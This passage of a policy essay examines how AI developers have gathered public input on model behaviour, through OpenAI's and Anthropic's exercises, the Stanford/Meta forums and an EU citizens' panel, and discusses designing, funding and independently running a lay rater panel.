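OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in the exercise. It chose the prompts itself, and requiring participants to read English skewed the selection. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it concedes that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. OpenAI does not describe choosing participants by lottery. It reports changes to the Spec but no measured effect on a model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

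### Forums with AI companies

Other companies have focused more on discussion. Meta ran forums on chatbots with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Democracy Technologies reports that participants attended two online sessions, on how chatbots should give advice and how they should interact with people. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports 1,500 participants from six countries across two such forums.

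A forum in November 2025 involved a larger group of companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants questioned experts, talked in small groups and read briefings that outside academics and nonprofits had checked for balance. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if the user had to approve the final step.

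Stanford calls the participants nationally representative samples but does not describe a lottery. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents the event as a consultation and does not promise to adopt the results. The Behavioural Insights Team concludes that such forums are feasible and produce concrete recommendations, but it designed and ran one that Meta sponsored. Stanford has announced another forum for 2026, with more companies.

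Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, writes that early attempts at public input were "easily siloed away from core governance". He worked on Meta's forums, which makes his criticism more credible.

Public bodies are more willing to use lotteries, but they don't necessarily commit to following a panel's recommendations either. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports on a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 EU countries, who discussed AI among other subjects. They made 23 recommendations, which the European Commission says will inform its work.

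| Exercise | Participants | How organizers chose them | Did anyone have to follow the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | 1,002 | Survey company's participants, balanced on four characteristics | No |
| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 | Open to English readers in 19 countries; no lottery described | No, internal reviewers decided |
| Forum on AI agents | 503 | Representative samples of two countries; no lottery described | No |
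| EU citizens' panel | About 150 | Random selection | No |

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans that would choose three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. A company could ignore the council, but it would lose access to federal contracts that require one of the chosen constitutions. Whoever writes the candidates would have considerable influence, as politicians do when juries choose between their bills.

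### Training, fatigue and rotation

Lay raters need to understand the task, but a developer that explains too much will teach them its own opinions. Another hour of training for everyone on a panel of 500 would cost less than $8,000, and is a better solution than excluding people who know little about AI, which makes the panel less representative. Outsiders could check the training material, as they did for the Stanford forum. Each practice comparison could come with a good argument for either answer, so that members learn how to compare answers without being told which one to choose.

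Fatigue is easier to manage on a large panel. The contractors in the budget each rate for 208 hours, while a member of the panel of 500 could finish by rating for an hour a week over four months. The developer could repeat pairs at the beginning and end of a session to find when people start to contradict themselves, and end sessions before that point.

Letting people stop whenever they like gives more weight to those who continue, and people who enjoy using chatbots are more likely to continue. If half of OpenAI's participants had ranked answers to 20 prompts and the other half to 5, the first half would have supplied 80 percent of the rankings. The per-rater averaging described earlier would correct this imbalance.

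Professional raters become faster and learn the guidelines well. That is useful for checking computer code, but they also learn what the developer likes from months of feedback. A panel can avoid this by rotating its members. For example, each member could serve for six months, with the developer replacing half the panel every three months. Newcomers and experienced members could then rate some of the same prompts, and a consistent difference between them would show that the work is changing people's judgments. For a panel of 500, this rotation requires about 50,000 letters a year, which costs $100,000. Longer terms make sense when members have a lot to learn, and Frazier proposes two years after a three-month briefing.

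### Privacy and languages

Quotas require personal information, and a few characteristics can identify someone. Seven characteristics with four categories each allow 16,384 combinations, so many members of a panel of 500 would have a combination that no other member shares. Anyone who recognized them could look up their views on abortion or religion.

The developer doesn't need this information for training. The Soft Panel method uses only each rater's weight, which a survey organization can calculate and pass on with a code number. The organization should round the weights, because an unusual one could reveal a rare combination of traits. It can also run the comparisons between groups itself and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. Members should be able to decline a question, as participants could in the PRISM study, which set no quota for "prefer not to say".

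Working in several languages raises the cost of a global panel. OpenAI let participants explain their choices in their own language, but they had to read the answers in English, which in many countries favors people with more education. Translating the answers would let others take part, but a translation can make a polite answer sound cold. To detect this, the developer could show bilingual raters the same pair in both languages. If they change their choice more often than raters who see a pair twice in one language, the translation has altered the answers.

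Splitting the panel also makes the results for each part less precise. With 2,500 people split equally among ten languages, each language has 250 raters, and the typical error on an evenly divided question is about 3 percentage points. A developer may have to accept that error for common languages and combine several years of ratings for rare ones.

### Who runs and pays for the panel

Even if a lottery chooses the raters, the developer still controls the prompts, the instructions and the pay, so it could stop paying after an unwelcome decision. It may also interpret the answers. Anthropic employees helped moderate the public's statements, and OpenAI employees decided which of the public's preferences to adopt. They may have done so fairly, but the public can't verify that.

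AI companies face the same difficulty with safety testing. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies engage them and define the limits they apply. They propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

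Sharing the cost among companies helps only partly. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes a body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. The companies say they modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin argues that the brokers' system works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it, and that the AI body has no such overseer. A jointly funded rater panel would depend less on any single company, but the companies share interests, such as avoiding rules that make their products less popular.

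Developers could pay several years' fees in advance to a university or survey organization, which would draw the lottery, hire the facilitators and choose a share of the prompts. No company could then punish the panel by withdrawing its money. The outside organization would also need supervision, since the employee who recruited his acquaintances for the Irish Citizens' Assembly worked for a company with no stake in the result. A regulator with the right to inspect the selection records would be a stronger check than publication alone.

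Before the panel meets, the developer should also announce which decisions it will follow. Rose cites Meta's Oversight Board, a group of experts that rules on difficult cases for the company, as proof that independent bodies can do this kind of work. A developer may have a good reason to refuse a decision, for example if a popular rule would make the chatbot easier to use for mass manipulation. In that case the outside organization should publish the panel's decision and the developer's reason for rejecting it.
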